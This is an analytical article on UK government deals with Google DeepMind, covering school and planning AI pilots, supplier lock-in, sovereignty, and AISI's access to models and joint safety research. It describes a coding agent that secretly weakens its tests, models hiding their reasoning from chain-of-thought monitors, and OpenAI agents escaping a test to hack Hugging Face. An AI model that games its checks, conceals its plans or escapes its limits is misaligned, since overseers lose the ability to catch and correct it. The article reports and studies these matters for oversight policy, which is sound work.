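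Ten hours is a fifth of a 50-hour week, so an average saving of that size would mean Gemini changed the job for most of the teachers in the pilot, but the typical teacher may have saved far less if ten hours is the maximum. The post doesn't give the number of participants, mention a comparison group or explain how the time was measured. If teachers estimated their own savings, they may have left out the time they spent correcting what Gemini wrote. Time spent on corrections also reduced Extract's gains. Northern Ireland has its own curriculum, so the pilot can't show how well a version for England would work.

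The second, stronger study was a randomised trial that Eedi, a British company with an online maths platform, ran with Google. It involved 165 pupils at five secondary schools, and chance decided who got which kind of tutoring. In some chat sessions, a human tutor helped the pupil. In others, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted each message, and a human tutor could rewrite it before the pupil saw it. The tutors sent about three-quarters of the drafts with almost no changes.

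The researchers then compared how pupils did on new problems from the next topic. Those who had worked with LearnLM solved 66.2%, and those who had worked with human tutors alone solved 60.7%. DeepMind quoted this 5.5-percentage-point advantage in its post without a margin of error. With so few pupils, chance could account for a good part of the gap, and the researchers called the trial exploratory.

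The result is still encouraging, because matching a good human tutor would be an achievement. But every pupil in the trial had a human tutor who either wrote the messages or checked them. The trial didn't test pupils using Gemini alone, or a teacher supervising thirty conversations at once, and a school would need one of those arrangements to save much money.

### Free help and lock-in

Critics of the government's closeness to AI companies mainly target deals that predate the DeepMind MoU. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced an agreement with Google Cloud. Google would train up to 100,000 civil servants and help public bodies leave old IT contracts. The government would pay nothing and held no tender. Campaigners called the deal "dangerously naive".

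Later that month Kyle signed the agreement with OpenAI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) sets out the parties' "shared intent", a phrase DSIT used again with DeepMind five months later. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, called the agreement "very thin on detail".

Neither remark was about the December agreement. Quinn called Britain's ties to Google "controversial" when reporting the agreement in *UK Gov Deepens AI Ties With Google in DeepMind Deal*, but was describing the whole relationship. Onwurah's complaint still fits the DeepMind MoU well, since the MoU has no targets or milestones. The complaint about the missing tender fits less well, because the MoU involves no purchase and DSIT held a competition for PlanAssist.

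The worry is that free help can lead to lock-in, where dependence on one supplier makes switching too expensive or slow. This can happen without anyone signing a long contract or breaking a rule. Suppose a department accepts free training and a cheap trial of an AI assistant. Its staff build their routines around one company's tools, its security team approves that company's cloud, and its files move there. When the trial ends, the department can hold a fair competition, but a rival's price now has to be low enough to offset the cost of retraining staff and moving the data. The original supplier knows this and can charge more.

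The Google Cloud agreement was meant to free public bodies that ministers said were locked into "ball and chain" contracts with older suppliers. It could do so and still make them dependent on Google.

The risk depends on how a tool is built, and for Extract it looks fairly low. The government's own engineers designed it, it exports records in common file formats, and they could try a different language model and score it on the same test documents. The incubator also said in 2025 that it planned to publish the code. However, Google's *Scaling the UK government's AI vision* stresses that the national service relies on Google Cloud, so moving it elsewhere would take work.

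PlanAssist carries more risk because its suppliers are building it and officers will use it in their daily casework. DSIT required it to work with councils' existing planning systems and listed 317 local planning authorities among its possible users. A council that has reorganised its work around the tool will not find it easy to stop using it.

### What ministers say in reply

Records of ministers' meetings have added to the same criticism. Departments regularly publish lists of the outside organisations that ministers meet, and Google appears in them. The lists show who gets access, but they usually describe the subject of a meeting in only a few words, so they can't show what a company asked for or whether a minister agreed to it.

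Kyle defended such meetings as part of the job. In 2024 he had argued that ministers should use "statecraft" with the biggest technology companies, much as they do with other countries, because those companies innovate on a scale that governments can't match. That is a reasonable argument for talking to Google often, but a weaker one for signing agreements without clear terms, since countries that deal with a more powerful neighbour usually want the details in writing.

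The government's formal answer is the procurement clause in the MoU, under which the partnership gives Google no advantage in competitions for public work. The clause addresses favouritism but not lock-in, which can make Google the cheapest choice even when officials treat every bidder equally.

The best argument for the deals is that the public sector needs the tools. England's councils receive around 350,000 planning applications a year, and their officers spend much of their time searching through documents. A few government engineers got Extract working in a 12-week experiment because they could build on models that companies had already spent huge sums to develop. The British state could not have trained a rival to Gemini, and if it had refused to use a company's model, officers would have had to keep redrawing maps by hand.

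### The argument over sovereignty

During 2026 the dispute widened from Google's influence in Whitehall to Britain's reliance on American AI in general. The US government temporarily limited access to new American models, which showed that British users could lose access even when neither they nor their suppliers had done anything wrong. According to Urbanist Architecture, the Financial Times was reporting by November that control and sovereignty would guide Britain's approach to AI.

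The two sides often mean different things by sovereignty. Google said that running Gemini on its cloud keeps the government's data "sovereign and secure", which is a claim about who can access the data. That claim is open to challenge because the CLOUD Act, an American law passed in 2018, can require American companies to hand over data they control even when they store it abroad. But a department with complete control of its data could still be unable to work if it lost access to the model.

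A limit on new models would do little immediate harm to planning tools. Extract already works with its current models, and reading old tree preservation orders doesn't require the latest one. Losing access to a model already in use would be much worse, especially once hundreds of councils relied on PlanAssist. Officers could return to manual assessment, but the return would be slow, and fewer staff might remember how to do it.

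Building a British equivalent of Gemini would remove that risk at enormous cost. A cheaper precaution is to keep a second model tested and ready, such as an open-weight model, which the government could download and run on its own computers. Another is to include the right to switch in contracts before a tool becomes indispensable. The government has limited time to do this with PlanAssist. DSIT estimated that the contract would end in May 2028, with a possible one-year extension. If the national rollout keeps to its timetable, ministers will be negotiating what comes next only months after the last councils start using the tool.

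## AI security: joint research, access to models and the independence of the tester

AISI can't test an unreleased Gemini model unless Google gives it access. This dependence is more awkward than the one councils may develop on Google as a supplier. The December 2025 research agreement added joint research to the testing AISI had done since November 2023.

AISI's staff test what a particular model can do, such as whether it would help someone break into a computer network, and how easily they can get round its safeguards. They then suggest fixes to the company. By April 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 models from leading developers, according to an answer by Narayan on Parallel Parliament. Joint research deals with more general problems, such as whether a way of catching misbehaviour works, and the two sides plan to publish the results together.

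Isaac and Larter promised to share DeepMind's "proprietary models, data and ideas", while the AI Security Institute (AISI) mentioned shared data and ideas but not models. The omission probably matters little, because DeepMind also promised AISI access to its frontier models in the MoU with DSIT.

### What the joint research covers

The best-established part of the research is chain-of-thought monitoring. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or a second model can read those steps for signs of trouble. For example, a coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests might write that the quickest way is to weaken the tests, then do so in a change that looks like routine tidying. A monitor that read only the code could miss this, but one that read the reasoning would probably catch it.

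Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the written steps reflect how the model reaches its answer, and sometimes they don't. Training can make the problem worse, because a model that is penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to follow the plan without writing it down. In July 2025 researchers from AISI, DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere published a joint paper that called such monitoring a "fragile opportunity" and urged developers to check that their models' reasoning stays readable. But DeepMind researchers reported the same year that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when the task was too hard to do without writing out the steps. That protection weakens as models manage harder tasks without visible reasoning. In December 2026 AISI reported that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

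A partnership has a clear advantage over outside testing here because, although AISI can measure how readable Gemini's reasoning is, only DeepMind can change how it trains the model.

Isaac and Larter also want to study socioaffective misalignment, in which a model follows its instructions but still harms someone's wellbeing. For example, a lonely man might ask a chatbot to keep him company in the evenings. It is patient and always agrees with him, and after a few months he has stopped ringing his friends. Scoring each reply separately would not reveal this harm. To detect it, researchers would probably have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

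DeepMind hasn't committed to anything so demanding. It plans to investigate the "ethical implications" of the problem, which could mean an experiment or a philosophical essay. An outside partner would be especially useful here because Google runs a consumer chatbot and benefits when people use it more, but AISI left this topic off its initial list.

The economic research will involve simulating real-world tasks in different environments. Experts will score and validate the tasks, though it isn't clear whether they will score the tasks themselves or an AI's attempts at them. The researchers will then sort the tasks by features such as complexity and how well they represent real work, and use the results to help predict long-term effects on the labour market.

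The sorting matters because a model can do most of the tasks on a list without being able to do the job. An AI that prepares tax returns perfectly from tidy records may be of limited use to an accountant whose clients bring disorganised receipts. Even with a good measure of what AI can do, employment would be hard to predict, because it also depends on what the AI costs, how much more work people want done once the work is cheaper, and whether the law requires a human to sign it off.

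It is unclear how much of this joint research the two organisations have finished. Both announcements promised joint publications, but neither gave a number or a date.

### What "priority technical access" might mean

In its MoU with DSIT, DeepMind promised AISI "priority technical access". The term suggests better access than an ordinary customer gets, but the MoU does not define it. Most importantly, it is unclear whether AISI will get a model before the public does, when the company can still fix a problem easily or delay the launch.

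The timing of access had already caused a dispute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took more than a month to publish detailed safety results. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Companies at the summit had promised to report publicly on their models' risks and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in testing. Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI had tested the model, but said AISI had received it only after its release.

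By its own account, Google did better with Gemini 3. When it launched the model in November 2025, a few weeks before signing the MoU, it said it had given AISI early access. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee had already expressed concern in 2024 about reports that AISI could not get some developers' models before release, although the companies had agreed to provide them.

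*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. Politico's headline named OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Google received the same request. If it did, being based in London would have given DeepMind little protection, because Google is an American company and AISI could not have enforced the MoU against it.

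A gap of 17 days would hardly affect a long research project, but it could use up most of the time for a test before release, since companies often give outside testers only a few weeks.

Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that ministers had worked with the developers and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). AISI was by then evaluating the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He did not say when AISI had received Argon, or whether Google had agreed to act on the results.

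The depth of access matters as much as the timing. A tester with an ordinary account sees roughly what a customer sees, while one with a version that has its safeguards removed can find out what the model could do if someone broke them. Research on chain-of-thought monitoring needs the raw reasoning, but Google normally shows Gemini's users only a summary. AISI may well get all of this access from DeepMind, and the joint research would be difficult without some of it, but the MoU doesn't guarantee it.

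The MoU also doesn't give AISI a right to publish its findings. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, raised a similar problem when he questioned Burnham on 30 November. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he said Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions are sensible, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. But without agreed rules, outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

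Access before release may also come too late. The AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their systems. A company can use a powerful model for its own coding and experiments long before selling it. The MoU's promise covers "frontier models", which could include models in internal use, but DSIT didn't make that explicit.

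### Signs of faster progress, and cyber defence

DeepMind also agreed to exchange more technical information with AISI, including "indicators of accelerating AI progress". The MoU doesn't list these indicators, but useful ones might include how much of DeepMind's code its models write, how much time they save its researchers, and how quickly each generation of models improves on the last. AISI can't learn much of this by testing a finished product, so the clause could be more valuable than another round of tests.

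AISI has been watching for such signs. Its directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In a passage that Burnham read to MPs, they said that developers had begun to use AI to make its successors, and that there was evidence of faster progress as a result. They were very unsure how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI with no people involved. The passages Burnham read out don't show whether any of the evidence came from DeepMind. The MoU has no schedule for sharing indicators and no agreed response if they rise sharply.

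On cyber security, DeepMind agreed to explore with the government how AI could "identify and remediate threats at scale". It already has two tools that could help. Big Sleep, which DeepMind developed with Google's security researchers, looks for software flaws that an attacker could exploit. It reads the code, identifies possible flaws and runs tests to check them. CodeMender traces a flaw to its cause, writes a patch and checks that the patch fixes the problem without breaking anything else. A person then reviews the result. DeepMind said in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months.

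Finding flaws and fixing them belong together, because a long list of flaws isn't much help to a department with nobody free to work on them. Leaving the flaws unfixed may even be dangerous if attackers find them with similar tools.

The government now has a programme of this kind, but it is not clear that DeepMind is involved. In his October statement Narayan said two pilots had used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories in 18 departments. The total doesn't show how serious they were, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) called them "potential" vulnerabilities. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme without naming Big Sleep, CodeMender or any other tool. The pilots show that the government wants what the MoU's cyber clause describes, but they can be counted as a result of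 the partnership only if they used DeepMind's tools.

### Can AISI judge a company it works with?

Suppose AISI found a serious fault in a Gemini model a week before its launch, and Google disagreed about how serious it was. AISI could warn ministers, who could complain to Google, but it could not stop the launch. If it published its findings against Google's wishes, it might get the next model later or not at all. Its researchers would also be criticising their co-authors. They might persuade themselves, sometimes correctly, that raising the fault privately would do more good than arguing in public.

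On 18 November, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when AISI and a company reach different conclusions about safety. In October, it had questioned Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about how they work with AISI, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

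Defenders of the present arrangement reply that AISI is useful because of this closeness. Companies know far more about their models than any government does, and they are more likely to explain a strange result to a colleague than to an inspector. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that AISI should become an independent body but not a regulator, since regulating would threaten its status as a trusted technical adviser. AISI seems to agree that it should not regulate, and said in October that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

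Evidence supports this reply. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want AISI to rely less on early access, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and with attracting excellent technical staff despite paying less than companies do. The British state would struggle to build that expertise if its researchers never worked with frontier models.

But most of these benefits come when AISI and Google want the same thing. Google has more reason to welcome a flaw it can fix before launch than a finding that would delay Gemini by three months while its competitors carried on, and the arrangement includes no way to settle a disagreement over such a finding. The joint papers raise a milder version of the problem, because readers can check a paper's methods but can't see which questions the two sides agreed not to pursue.

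AISI's letter to Burnham is good evidence that it can still say unwelcome things. AISI wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. It also believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The warning covers DeepMind's models, but the published extracts don't single out any developer, and criticising the industry as a whole is easier than telling the public that one company's next product is unsafe.

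Movement between government and the companies adds to the suspicion. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, has become Anthropic's managing director of international affairs. He wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and DSIT and DeepMind signed their MoU partly to deliver it. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, and at first intended to keep that job alongside his new one.

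Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected in a letter to Narayan on 4 September. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the two roles "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what checks the government had made before agreeing to them. Clifford decided to leave ARIA after all, but to stay as interim chair for six months, according to *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, an opinion piece for openDemocracy by the campaigner Tom Darling. Clifford said he didn't want his new role to become a distraction, and that nobody had asked him to resign. Darling wants a legal cooling-off period for people who move from making policy to working for the companies it affects.

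Clifford's move is weak evidence about AISI's treatment of Gemini, because his new employer competes with DeepMind. But DeepMind and its rivals pay well for the skills AISI's researchers have. A researcher who hopes to work at DeepMind in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whatever the rules on access.

### Whether Parliament will give AISI legal powers

In July OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In her letter, Onwurah also asked Narayan whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that, or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. She wanted a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it.

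In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Soon afterwards he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, but a lawyer quoted by Breese called this an overstatement. Even if Narayan were right, copyright law would not help AISI get access to models that companies train in America and sell in Britain.

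By 12 October Narayan's tone had changed. In a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." The government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that organisations would report AI incidents and near misses. That could help AISI learn from failures. But Narayan did not propose giving AISI the right to test models or the power to delay them.

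Before AISI took its present name in 2025, the government had gone further, telling MPs that it would consult on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models and put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026 the business committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identified ten gaps in the country's defences, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and the lack of any power to halt a deployment, and made recommendations on each.

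Parliament could give AISI a right of access to models without making it a regulator. The law could require developers to hand over models for AISI to test, and give another body the power to act on the results. That would preserve much of what the Tony Blair Institute values. AISI would also no longer have to fear losing access to the next model, though a company might provide only what the law required, without its engineers' help. Enforcement would be even harder, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but a company might delay its launch there, and the US government might object.

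For now Burnham is pursuing an international agreement. On 30 November he told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks, perhaps from inside the companies. He wants the G20 countries to agree on such principles while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027, although he accepted that the world had to act before the leaders' summit that November. He had spoken to Hassabis two days before the hearing.
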